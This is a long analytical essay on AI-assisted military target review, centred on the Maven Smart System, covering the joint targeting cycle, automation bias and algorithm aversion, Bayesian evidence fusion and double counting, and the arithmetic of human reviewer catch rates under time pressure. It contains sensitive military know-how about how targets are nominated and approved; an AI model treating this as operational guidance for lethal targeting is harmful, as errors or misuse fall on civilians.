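# AI-assisted target review and human judgement under time pressure: the evidence on accuracy and automation bias

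## How a target is reviewed, and what the dispute is about

Targeting is the procedure an armed force uses to decide what to attack and with which weapon, and afterwards to judge whether the attack worked. Computers have been part of it for decades, for instance by helping air defence crews pick out aircraft. Since about 2017, software has done more of the work before a person looks. Several armed forces now use decision-support systems, which gather and analyse data and offer a person information, a ranking or a recommendation, but leave the formal decision to that person. Supporters say these systems improve on the judgement of tired people with minutes to decide. Critics say people defer to the software, so it shapes the decisions it is supposed to support.

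The system at the centre of the American debate is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the US military. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over soon afterwards. The name "Maven" is often used for two different things, which Matt Mande and Gregory Allen distinguish in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. One is a set of image-recognition models that find objects in drone and satellite pictures. The other is the Maven Smart System, a shared map and database where those detections appear alongside the rest of a command's information. By March 2026 every US combatant command used the system, according to Bloomberg Government's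 *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), and NATO has its own version.

### From detection to strike

The US manual on joint targeting, *JP 3-60* (2018), describes a cycle of six phases, some of which can run at the same time. A commander first sets objectives and limits. Analysts then study the enemy as a collection of systems, such as air defence or fuel supply, break each system into parts, and open an electronic file on any part that might be worth attacking. Nomination, a proposal to treat a particular person, vehicle or building as a target, also happens during this phase.

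Two reviews follow, vetting and validation, which outsiders often take for one. Vetting is optional. Intelligence agencies re-examine the targets that the commander thinks analysts are most likely to have mischaracterised, or that may serve civilians as well as the enemy. The manual advises against vetting every target because the agencies could not cope, and the commander does not have to follow their findings. Validation applies to every candidate target. A board or similar body checks whether the target fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals, schools, religious sites and embassies, but it protects a building only if someone has entered that building on it.

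In the third phase, planners match weapons to the target, and certified staff produce a collateral-damage estimate, a forecast of the harm to civilians and civilian property from each type of weapon. Under *JP 3-60*, the estimate may not be the sole basis for the decision, and a strike whose expected harm passes a set threshold goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The commander then approves, amends or rejects the prioritised list. Units plan their missions, confirm that the target is still at its recorded location and still worth hitting, and strike. The last step is to assess what the weapon hit, what else it damaged, and whether to attack again.

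All of this describes deliberate targeting, which means striking targets that staff researched and approved in advance. This work can start before a war, because commands keep target files for conflicts they plan for. Dynamic targeting means striking targets found or changed during an operation, often within minutes. It belongs to what the manual calls current operations, usually the present 24 hours, and has its own six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. To "fix" a target is to confirm what it is and exactly where it is. The legal check, the no-strike check, the collateral-damage estimate and the approval all happen in the single step called "target". The same general standards apply as in deliberate targeting, but the manual allows for staff knowing the target in less detail before the strike. Where one aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon, coordination and approval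 can be reduced further.

The two overlap more than their names suggest. A commander may decide months ahead that a certain kind of mobile missile launcher is worth striking on sight, so a decision made in minutes can rest on much earlier thought. Review of a deliberate list can also be rushed. Ten reviewers who split a thousand entries over eight hours have less than five minutes for each, however long the files have existed.

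### What the software does along the way

Maven can help at nearly every one of these steps. At detection, recognition models scan live satellite or drone images and draw a yellow box around whatever looks like a target. Other feeds appear on the same map. CSIS reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was drawing on 179 data sources in 2024 and has added more since. This is usually called data fusion, which means combining reports from several sensors or databases into one estimate, but descriptions of Maven use the term more loosely. The distinction matters because an analyst who sees a radar track and a drone picture on one screen still has to combine them, whereas an algorithm can merge them into a single probability, and the two methods can fail in different ways.

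At the identification stage, a person confirms or rejects the label. Large language models now help by letting an analyst question the data in ordinary English and by looking for patterns across thousands of detections. Nominating a target takes very little effort. In a demonstration in March 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, moved a detection into the targeting workflow with "left click, right click, left click", a phrase that Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death* quotes with evident horror. The software then proposes and ranks aircraft and weapons for the strike, based on factors such as distance, fuel and time to arrive. The user picks one, orders the strike, and watches the result through the same feeds. Stanley boasted that the job had previously needed eight or nine separate systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

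Public accounts give the least detail about the steps at which a wrong target would have to be removed from the list. Maven can show where civilians and no-strike zones are, which helps a reviewer who looks, but this is a weaker safeguard than a test that compares each entry with recent evidence and stops the process when the two disagree. The strike on a school at Minab, in the 2026 war with Iran, has since drawn attention to this gap.

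### Finding, ranking and checking

Much of the argument about AI targeting goes wrong because people use evidence about one function to settle a question about another. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) lists detection, validation, nomination and prioritisation as separate tasks for which a command might use AI. Three functions matter most for judging accuracy. Finding means picking a possible target out of a mass of data. Ranking means ordering candidates by importance or by how likely they are to be hostile. Checking means establishing whether the entry for a target already on a list is correct and up to date.

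A case from 2019 shows how detection can succeed while the overall judgement fails. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven's recognition software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts the case, drawing on Katrina Manson's book about the project and the survivor's interview with the broadcaster NPR. The survivor, a farm labourer named Barakat, lost an arm. He told NPR that he and two friends, who both died, were driving home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review, so the facts remain contested. If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake lay in deciding what the vehicle was. A more sensitive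 detector would not have prevented that mistake, and would only have found more vehicles that could be misidentified.

Ranking has a different weakness, because once somebody sets a cut-off score, everyone above it is treated as an enemy. Unlike finding, which adds candidates for strikes, checking can only remove them. A false alarm from a checking tool takes up a few minutes of a reviewer's time, though there is also a risk, since reviewers may stop looking for themselves once they expect the tool to warn them. A person could therefore consistently welcome software that tests old target files against new imagery and oppose software that scores residents of a town.

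### The case for the software

Stanley said that AI tools let troops "make better decisions, faster", Breaking Defense reported. Mande and Allen also argue that Maven can speed up targeting without loss of rigour or quality of judgement. This view rests on several arguments, some stronger than others.

The first argument is that more data comes in than people can look at. A technology chief at Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's images. Without software, then, most of the evidence bearing on a strike goes unread, including evidence that would have cleared the target. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, also argues that software saves time. He estimated in an interview that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per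 cent analysing it. The exact numbers shouldn't be relied on, but the reasoning is sound enough. If software gathers the data, a person with ten minutes can spend most of them analysing it.

A classifier also does not get worse late in a long shift or fear for its life, and it may look for civilians as consistently as it looks for tanks. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* describes Maven's image recognition as telling friendly forces, enemies and civilians apart, but gives no figure for how often it is right. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues call such hopes an "optimistic story" in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*. They cite Ian Langford, who writes that AI already lets militaries make more accurate decisions, and describe a wider expectation that it will reduce unintended civilian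 deaths.

The strongest version of the claim is that, given the same few minutes, a person will make fewer bad decisions with the software than without it. This can be true even if the software is sometimes wrong. Mande and Allen support their claim about speed with figures on output. To support their claim about quality, they mainly describe the interface, in which humans validate what the models label. That is a reason to think quality could hold up, but the question is whether it does.

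### The case against

Critics start from the same few minutes and draw the opposite conclusion. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, made by the civilian-harm monitor Airwars with the AI Now Institute, follows a fictional strike from start to finish. An algorithm scores a man called Christo seven out of ten for likely membership of the enemy army, and the system classes anyone who scores seven or above as a member. An analyst has three minutes to review the evidence: machine-translated social media posts, a map of his contacts, and camera sightings near a base. She cannot check the translations in that time, so she skips the rest of the evidence and confirms the score. A fictional case cannot show how often this happens, but it illustrates well how a review can meet every formal requirement while adding almost no information.

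Witnesses similarly warned Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary of the word "support" because it assumes that the software strengthens the human role, when in some cases it appears to weaken it. The legal version of this argument is that a recommendation can shape a person's decision even when they are formally free to reject it.

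Dobos and colleagues give the pessimists' reasons why a trained officer would go along with a machine. Accepting a ready-made answer takes less effort than thinking. Through "moral buffering", a person who shares a decision with a machine feels less to blame if it turns out badly, and so may take less care over it. Over time, officers who seldom make such judgements unaided may lose the ability to make them.

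The other half of the critics' case would hold even if reviewers never deferred to the software. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) points out that the law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and that armies have often held back because they could not find or process more targets. An AI system could generate fifty targets in a day, while a human-led process might identify a hundred legitimate ones in a year. Even if all fifty were lawful, the destruction would be far greater. Shereshevsky, who developed this argument with Yuval Shany, acknowledges that it is theoretical. He also leaves open whether an army set on widespread destruction would cause much less of it without the software.

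Shabibi looked at the early use of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm. This is weaker than evidence that Maven did damage, but the burden of proof is arguably on those who promise improvement.

### Trusting too much and trusting too little

In the dispute about deference, automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Christo's analyst shows this bias if the scoring system is often wrong and she confirms its scores anyway.

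Automation bias can lead to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on wrong advice from the software. For example, the software labels a lorry carrying irrigation pipes as a rocket launcher, and the officer approves the strike even though the pipes are visible in the video. An omission error is failing to act or notice something because the software raised no alert. For example, children gather in the courtyard beside a target, the software does not flag them, and the analyst does not check the courtyard because he or she has come to wait for alerts.

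Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, means rejecting machine advice that is right, or better than one's own judgement. An officer might order a strike on a building he remembers as a barracks, despite a software warning that it is now a clinic. Aversion can kill civilians just as deference can, which people forget when they treat distrust of the machine as the safe choice. Shereshevsky criticises legal and ethical writers for assuming automation bias and largely overlooking aversion. His own experiment with two colleagues found no sign of the bias. In an experiment by Dobos and colleagues, AI labels made no detectable difference to what Australian officer cadets did. These results don't settle the matter, but they show that claims about automation bias need to be tested.

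A commission error does not by itself prove automation bias. If a system is right 99 times in 100 and a reviewer would be right only 80 times unaided, it is sensible for her to always follow the system, even though she will make one commission error per hundred cases. The goal is calibrated reliance, which means following advice more often when it is more likely to be right. To measure that, a researcher needs to know how reviewers behave both when the system is right and when it is wrong, and a list of disasters includes only cases where it was wrong.

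A correlated error is a mistake shared by sources or reviewers that appear independent, and good calibration may not correct it. For example, three databases might list a building as a military store because each contains a copy of the same outdated record, and an analyst could mistake this for three independent confirmations.

### What would count as better

Supporters and critics can both be right, because they are often counting different things. In a hypothetical example, a command carries out 100 strikes, of which 10 hit the wrong target. With new software it carries out 1,000, of which 40 hit the wrong target. The share of wrong strikes falls from 10 per cent to 4 per cent, a large improvement in accuracy, but their number rises from 10 to 40. The share measures how reliable a single decision is, but people living under the bombing have more reason to care about the number.

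Missed threats also count, since a reviewer who refuses every nomination never approves a wrong strike but also never stops a missile launcher. Civilian deaths need a separate measure, because a strike on the wrong building may kill nobody if the building is empty, and a strike on the right one may kill the family next door. Lawfulness does not closely match any of these measures. A commander who acts in good faith on careful but mistaken intelligence may have broken no law, while a strike on a correctly identified target is unlawful if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Officials most like to give figures for output, such as the 13,000 targets in 38 days that Stanley cited for the war with Iran, but output is not evidence about any of the five measures.

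Whether AI assistance improves accuracy also depends on what it is compared with. A test should compare a hurried person alone, the machine alone, and the two together, because leaving one out can mislead. Suppose the person is right in 80 of 100 cases, the machine in 90, and the two together in 85. A supporter could truthfully report that the machine improved human judgement, but it would be equally true that the person made the machine's results worse by overruling good advice. That would not be enough to justify removing the person, who may be there to catch rare and terrible mistakes that the test did not contain, or to answer for the decision. But it would show that having a human make the final decision does not guarantee accuracy.

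The comparison is fair only if time and cases stay the same, and in real operations they tend not to. A command that saves eight minutes per target can give the reviewer more time on each target or use the minutes to review more targets. The case for the software depends on the reviewer getting at least some of that time.

Some people who make targeting decisions under time pressure are in combat themselves, like the commander at Barisha, who was on the ground in the middle of a raid. But *JP 3-60* places most of the planning for current operations in a joint operations centre, and Maven is largely a tool for headquarters staff. These people are not under fire, so the argument that machines do not panic is much weaker for them, though the arguments about fatigue and overload keep their force. Their shortage of time also has more than one cause. Sometimes a launcher is about to fire and they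 have only minutes. At other times the pace comes from the number of targets the command has chosen to strike that day, which a commander could reduce.

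## What probability says about combining sources and reviewers

Part of the argument about accuracy is arithmetic. Several weak sources can together make a strong case if they are independent of one another, and a reviewer who can tell wrong nominations from right ones can remove mistakes. The worked examples use made-up figures that keep the sums easy and do not describe any real targeting system.

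### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose analysts want to know whether a warehouse is a military store. They believe that one warehouse in ten in the district is, which gives prior odds of 1 to 9. They then receive a radar report of lorries arriving at night. Such reports turn up for 90 per cent of military stores and 10 per cent of civilian warehouses, so the report is nine times likelier if the warehouse is military. That 9 is the likelihood ratio. By Bayes' theorem, the new odds equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio, and with several independent sources the ratios all multiply:

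posterior odds = prior odds × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

After the radar report, the odds are 1/9 × 9, or 1 to 1, which is a probability of 50 per cent. If a drone picture also has a likelihood ratio of 9, the odds rise to 9 to 1, or 90 per cent. Neither source alone would justify much confidence. Fusion can also weaken the case against a target. A recent photograph of children's play equipment in the yard, with a likelihood ratio of 1/9, would bring the probability back down to 50 per cent.

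Intelligence agencies have known this rule for decades. Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, which the CIA released in 1994, describes research in which analysts judged only the likelihood ratio of each new item of evidence and a machine did the multiplying. Some psychologists had found that people seemed better at weighing a single item than at drawing a conclusion from all the evidence, which is still a good argument for fusion software.

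The formula requires sources to be independent only in the sense that their mistakes are unrelated. Two good sources will still often agree, because they show the same building. But if a bakery is mistaken for a military store on radar, the same mistake must be no more likely than usual in the drone picture.

### Rare targets and false alarms

The prior odds matter as much as the evidence, and people easily forget them. If a region has 100,000 vehicles and 100 of them are missile launchers, a detector that flags 99 per cent of the launchers and 1 per cent of everything else will find 99 launchers and raise 999 false alarms. A flagged vehicle then has about a 9 per cent chance of being a launcher. The detector is accurate by any ordinary standard, but launchers are so rare that 1 per cent of the other vehicles outnumbers them ten to one.

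The US National Security Agency tried to identify terrorist couriers in Pakistan from their mobile phone records, according to leaked slides reproduced in The Intercept's *SKYNET*. Its classifier had a false alarm rate of 0.18 per cent when set to miss half the couriers. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* applied that rate to the 55 million people in the records and got about 99,000 false positives. If 2,000 of those 55 million people were couriers (an illustrative guess), the classifier would find 1,000 of them, and about one in a hundred of the people it flagged would be a courier.

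This does not mean that the agency killed 99,000 people, or any particular number. SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?* considered that reading of the slides and answered "probably not". Being flagged does not mean being targeted in a strike, and the slides describe an experiment with only seven known couriers, too few to estimate a miss rate precisely. But the base-rate problem would remain even if the error rates were measured perfectly.

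Fusing the results of two detectors can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose a second detector, as accurate as the first and with independent errors, checks the 1,098 flagged vehicles. It would flag 98 of the 99 launchers and about 10 of the 999 false alarms, so about nine in ten vehicles flagged by both would be launchers. But if the second detector makes the same mistakes as the first, it will flag nearly all the false alarms again.

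### When the second source is a copy

If the second source in the warehouse example is a database entry that someone typed in from the radar report, it will read "military" whenever the report does, even when the report is wrong. The entry adds no information, so its likelihood ratio, given the first report, is 1, and the correct probability stays at 50 per cent. Software that treats the entry as independent will still multiply the odds by 9 and show 90 per cent. A commander who treated a hundred such warehouses as military would expect 10 mistakes and make 50. A second copy would raise the displayed figure to almost 99 per cent, although the correct probability would still be 50 per cent.

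This is an extreme case of correlated error, which engineers have long studied as double counting. According to *Bayesian data fusion with shared priors* (2022), double counting happens when a system uses the same data several times without the user's knowledge, for instance because the data reached the fusion point by several routes. *Event-Triggered Distributed Target Tracking via PRIMEX* (2026) corrects for it by dividing out whatever the sources share. For the warehouse, 9 × 9 ÷ 9 leaves 9, and the probability goes back to 50 per cent. But the system has to recognise which incoming information derives from earlier exchanges, and the same paper describes this as impractical in sensor networks with limited bandwidth. An old intelligence database may pose the same difficulty if nobody recorded where an entry came from.

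Engineers who cannot trace the overlap use cautious methods instead. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, recommends covariance intersection, which gives up some precision to combine estimates without assuming anything about how their errors are related. It also advises engineers to keep comparing a system's actual errors with the errors it predicts, since a persistent gap suggests that they have overlooked a correlation. A targeting staff could make the same comparison, but only if it investigates its strikes thoroughly enough to learn which ones were wrong.

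Most sources in practice fall somewhere between copies and strangers. If their errors follow a normal distribution with equal variance, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, then k sources are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones, a result that Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, take from earlier work on fusion. With ρ at 0.5, three sources are worth one and a half. A hundred are worth just under two. A map with 179 feeds may therefore hold far less evidence than the number suggests, though nobody can say how much less without knowing the correlations.

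An analyst can also discount reports from the same source too heavily. Shao and colleagues gave language models six reports, three from each of two sources, and compared the models' estimates with the exact answer. They then told the models to count each source only once. When the three reports from a source were copies, the instruction improved the estimates of one model, Claude Haiku 5.5. When the reports erred independently, two stronger models followed the instruction almost perfectly and their estimates got worse, because they were discarding real evidence. Counting each database once is sensible for an analyst who suspects copying, but it cannot replace knowing where the entries came from.

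### Where the assumptions fail in war

Sources that share a record also share its faults, and RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* attributes the Minab school strike to faulty historical data. Deception makes the formula wrong for a different reason. If ten objects on a road are one launcher, one decoy and eight ordinary lorries, the prior odds of a launcher are again 1 to 9. Two sensors are each nine times as likely to report "launcher" for a launcher as for a lorry, but the decoy fools both. After two positive reports, the launcher and the decoy each have a weight of 81, against 8 for all the lorries together, so the probability of a launcher is about 48 per cent. Software with no data on decoys would show 90 per cent. Adding more sensors that the decoy can fool brings the true figure closer to 50 per cent but never past it, so raising it further would take a sensor that the enemy did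 not plan for.

A likelihood ratio can also become outdated as conditions change. The ratio of 9 depended on civilian warehouses seldom taking deliveries at night. If aid agencies start moving food after dark to avoid air attack, night deliveries might occur at 45 per cent of civilian warehouses instead of 10 per cent, and the ratio would drop to 2. Two sources with a ratio of 2, even if still independent, give a probability of 31 per cent. Zlotnick described this problem as the limited lifespan of evidence. Analysts have to recheck from time to time whether the values they gave old items still hold.

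Zlotnick also noticed that an analyst's view of a report depends on what he already believes. In 1962, Cuban refugees said they had seen objects like missiles near Havana, and an analyst who thought Moscow would never do anything so foolish found the refugees hard to believe. An analyst who has just read "90 per cent" on a screen may dismiss a contrary report in the same way, even though that report may be the only independent source in the file.

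All of this applies across products. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, argue that as machine prediction gets easier, good data and clear judgement become more valuable, and that both may be missing in war. Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, lists corrupted data and spoofing by an adversary's AI among the reasons adequate data is often unavailable. So the formula is sound, but its likelihood ratios are least reliable in the conditions where armies most want to use it.

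### What a reviewer adds

A human reviewer fits into the same arithmetic. Let e be the share of nominations that are wrong, c the share of the wrong ones that the reviewer catches, and r the share of the right ones that the reviewer rejects by mistake. The wrong share of strikes is then

e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − r)]

The numerator is the wrong nominations that get through, and the denominator is all the nominations that get through. Suppose software produces 1,000 nominations and e is 10 per cent, so 100 are wrong. A careful reviewer might have c = 60 per cent and r = 10 per cent, and a cursory one c = 10 per cent and r = 0. For comparison, suppose the older, slower process produced 100 strikes, 20 of them wrong.

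| Process (illustrative) | Strikes | Wrong strikes | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow process | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 1,000 nominations, careful review | 850 | 40 | 4.7% |
| 1,000 nominations, cursory review | 990 | 90 | 9.1% |

Even with the cursory reviewer, 90 strikes go wrong instead of 20, although the error rate is less than half that of the slow process. To bring the number back to 20, the careful reviewer would have to catch 80 per cent of the errors, or the command would have to accept only 500 nominations. If an army struck all fifty targets a day that Shereshevsky imagines, its error rate would have to fall to about 0.1 per cent to keep the year's total at 20 wrong strikes.

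Better weapons do not help with this kind of error. The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* points out that a strike can count as technically "precise" if it hits its intended target, even when choosing that target was a mistake.

Review lowers the share of strikes that are wrong only if c is larger than r. A reviewer who rejects one nomination in ten at random has c = r = 10 per cent, and leaves 90 wrong strikes in 900, which is the same 10 per cent that the software started with. A rejection rate is therefore not proof of scrutiny, even if an official cites it as such, because it doesn't show whether the rejected nominations were wrong.

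A reviewer's approval is evidence that the target is right, with a likelihood ratio of (1 − r)/(1 − c). The ratio is 2.25 for the careful reviewer but only 1.11 for the cursory one, so the cursory reviewer's approval gives the commander almost no new information.

Researchers can measure c and r where the truth is known. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of faces, most of which commercial face recognition software had wrongly matched. The volunteers caught about 91 per cent of the false matches at the software's loosest setting, but about 79 per cent at the strictest, because the false matches that survive a strict setting are between people who look alike. They also rejected about a third of the true matches. The strictest setting is still much safer overall, since it lets through about a hundred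 times fewer false matches for people to review. But c evidently depends on which errors the software leaves for the reviewer, and better software tends to leave harder ones.

These values are probably more favourable than real targeting would produce, because the photographs were sharp, the volunteers had no time limit, and nobody told them what the software had decided.

### A second pair of eyes

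If one reviewer leaves 40 wrong strikes, a second who can also veto would cut that to 16 in 745, assuming the second has the careful reviewer's figures and makes mistakes independently of the first. If both read the same file and the file is wrong, the second may catch none of what the first missed, leaving all 40. The second may still reject some good targets, so the error rate could rise slightly.

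Reviewers can share a bias even when they work from different files. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of blood. When only 10 per cent of the images showed such cells, the students missed 51.1 per cent of them. Taking the majority view of seven students raised the miss rate, because a majority is usually wrong when its average member is more likely to be wrong than right. A target reviewer looking for occasional wrong nominations has a similar task, and more accurate software makes it harder by making the errors rarer. Targeting staff can avoid this problem with majority votes by letting any single reviewer stop a strike, but they would also lose more good targets.

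Using a second AI model as the checker has the same problem. Two models may agree because both are right or because they share an error, and *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that agreement cannot distinguish the two. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were substantially more correlated among accurate models, and among models from the same developer. People find such agreement persuasive. In a question-answering contest described in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), AI advice misled teams in 1.7 per cent of the cases where they had started with a correct answer. That figure rose above 10 per cent when several AIs agreed on a wrong answer.

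### Less time for each case

Hurry lowers c. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model the chance of missing an error after a review of length t as

p(t) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞)e^(−κt)

where p₀ is the chance of missing it with no review, p∞ is a floor that no amount of review can remove, and κ is the reviewer's skill. Each extra minute helps, but by less than the one before. For an illustration, let the floor be 10 per cent, let a nomination with no review always pass, and let every three minutes of review halve the number of catchable errors that remain. A team has 900 minutes of reviewing time in total, and 10 per cent of nominations are wrong.

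| Minutes per nomination | Nominations | Wrong ones | Share caught (c) | Wrong ones approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 100 | 10 | 79% | 2 |
| 3 | 300 | 30 | 45% | 16–17 |
| 1 | 900 | 90 | 19% | 73 |

Nine times as many nominations produce more than thirty times as many wrong approvals, even though the software is no less accurate, because reviewers have more nominations to judge and also make errors at a higher rate when rushed, and the two effects multiply.

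The curve is an assumption, but some evidence supports its general shape. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer that could look up individual lines of a company's accounts. With one look-up, the reviewer caught 32 per cent of the planted errors, about twice what a random look-up would have caught, and with nine it caught them all. For human reviewers, Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites research finding that patent examiners searched less and granted more patents after promotions that cut their hours for each application, and that those patents were less likely to be valid. Bartolucci and Vivo add that a reviewer facing a queue may be acting rationally by checking less, because each minute on one case delays all the others. It would be unfair to attribute that to laziness or to trust in the machine.

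Estimating how long reviewers had for each target requires knowing how many reviewers there were and how many cases each handled. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, Arquilla instead divides the day by the roughly 500 targets hit daily in the opening weeks of the war with Iran, and gets just under three minutes per target. This assumes that one person considered one target at a time, around the clock. Twenty reviewers working in parallel would have had nearly an hour for each, and staff may have researched many of the targets long before. Arquilla's other figure, under four seconds, comes from an ambition to hit 1,000 targets an hour. However, Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes the goal as helping a commander process 1,000 "tactical decisions" an hour, and not every tactical decision is a strike.

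### When advice improves a decision

So far the reviewer has only been able to say yes or no to a list. Often, though, a person has a view of his own and the software offers another. In a two-way choice, such as military or civilian, advice can only change the outcome when the two disagree, and then exactly one of them is right. Let a be the share of disagreements in which the machine is right. Let v be the rate at which the person rejects right advice, and w the rate at which the person accepts wrong advice. Out of all disagreements, the person gains a(1 − v) by switching to a right answer and loses (1 − a)w by abandoning one. Advice therefore helps if

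a(1 − v) > (1 − a)w

Suppose a person and a machine disagree in 100 cases, and the person accepts right advice half the time (v = 0.5) and wrong advice a fifth of the time (w = 0.2). If the machine is right in 70 of those cases (a = 0.7), the person alone would be right in 30. Advice corrects 35 mistakes and causes 6, so the person ends up right in 59, compared with 70 if they always followed the machine. If the machine is right in 30 cases (a = 0.3), the person alone would be right in 70. Advice corrects 15 mistakes and causes 14, so the person ends up right in 71, compared with 30 if they always followed the machine. Advice from a machine that is wrong in most disagreements can therefore still do slightly more good than harm, as long as the person accepts right advice much more readily than wrong advice. Someone who cannot tell right advice from wrong gains only if the machine is right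 in more than half of the disagreements.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) estimated these rates from ten civilian datasets covering tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. The machine was right in about 62 per cent of disagreements. People rejected correct advice 66 per cent of the time and accepted wrong advice 20 per cent of the time. With these rates, the formula gives a gain of about 13 correct answers per 100 disagreements. On the whole, people rejected too much correct advice to get the full benefit. Rates for military reviewers have to come from studies such as *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares West Point cadets with the general public.

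*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested displays that added explanations and a breakdown of the AI's reasoning by type of data. People followed the AI more often with these displays, but they were no better at telling good advice from bad. Their results still improved because the AI was right in 75 per cent of trials. With a worse AI, the same displays would have done harm.

Berger and colleagues propose that a person and the AI decide separately, and that a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, breaks any tie. This method was more accurate than ordinary advice in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points, but it needed the second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases. When the AI was wrong, the method was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice. It was more accurate overall because those cases were the minority, which is less reassuring if they are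 the ones that lead to an attack on a clinic.

The break-even condition counts all mistakes equally, which few people would do in war. Suppose a command considers one wrong strike as bad as six missed targets, and keep a = 0.7, v = 0.5 and w = 0.2. When the software recommends a strike and the person would have held back, 100 disagreements lead to 35 more real targets being struck and 6 wrong strikes. Those wrong strikes are as bad as 36 missed targets, so the advice does slightly more harm than good. When the software recommends holding back and the person would have struck, the same rates prevent 35 wrong strikes and cause 6 real targets to be missed, so the advice does far more good than harm. Software advising the same officer with the same accuracy can therefore be harmful when it recommends strikes, even though it is very useful when it recommends against them.

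## The argument that the software shapes the decision

Any estimate of how many errors a reviewer catches starts when a nomination reaches the reviewer. Some lawyers and political scientists think this is too late to start, because the software and the people who set it up have already settled much of the decision by then. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo (2025) conclude from reports of Israel's war in Gaza that such software now helps identify, select and nominate targets. They think this can restrict human involvement in legally significant decisions, or even exclude it, and they criticise the common view that these systems are harmless aids that add to human decision-making without influencing it.

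In a 2025 submission to the United Nations, published by the Asser Institute, Dorsey, Bo, Ingvild Bode and Elke Schwarz argue that people tend to regard the software's mistakes as tolerable because they expect human oversight to catch them. They add that the software also affects how well people can oversee it, since it is complex and speeds up the process. If that is right, human review isn't an independent safeguard, and a reviewer who catches most errors with one system may catch few with another.

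In a hypothetical case, a command wants to find the members of an armed group who move its rockets around a valley of 40,000 people. It has software that gives every resident a score from 0 to 100.

### Before the reviewer looks

Target-review software might draw on phone records, drone footage and old police files. A vet who phones dozens of farms and drives out to them at odd hours could look like someone moving rockets. If nobody had loaded the register of vets, his file would contain nothing that pointed to an innocent explanation, and even a thoroughly sceptical analyst could find no reason to doubt the file. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, argues more generally that software lets people search for patterns in more data than anyone could read, but that its outputs lack the context needed to understand human behaviour.

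Somebody also has to decide whether membership includes only men who carry weapons, or also a man who cooks for them or a shopkeeper who pays them protection money. Then somebody has to choose a cut-off score. If 200 residents score 80 or more and 900 score 70 or more, choosing 70 instead of 80 adds 700 people to the list. The person who chose the cut-off may have done so months earlier from test results, without reviewing any of those 700 people.

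A publication from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns that the more information a system extracts from data, the more assumptions it rests on and the greater the risk of bias. A record of who phoned whom involves few assumptions, a membership score involves many, and a ranked list of proposed strikes involves more still. Bode therefore suggests that a strong machine influence may matter less in processing data than in nominating targets.

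One objection to this argument is that people have always shaped commanders' choices in the same way. An intelligence officer picks a dozen reports out of three hundred for the morning briefing, and a red symbol on a paper map also influences what the commander thinks. Nadibaidze and colleagues note that armed forces have used computerised decision support for decades, for example to calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Lauren Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, adds that complex systems have long withheld large amounts of data from their users, partly by design.

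This reply shows that critics can't object merely because software shapes decisions, since no commander could decide anything from unsorted raw data. They have to show that software shapes decisions worse, or in ways that are harder to correct, and they have some grounds for saying so. A commander can ask a briefing officer which report she trusts least, but Taylor Kate Woodcock and Jessica Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, argue that a single smooth interface over many layers of computation makes it difficult to ask where an item came from or how good it is. A badly chosen cut-off in the software also affects every case at once, whereas a briefing officer's odd assumption affects only one headquarters.

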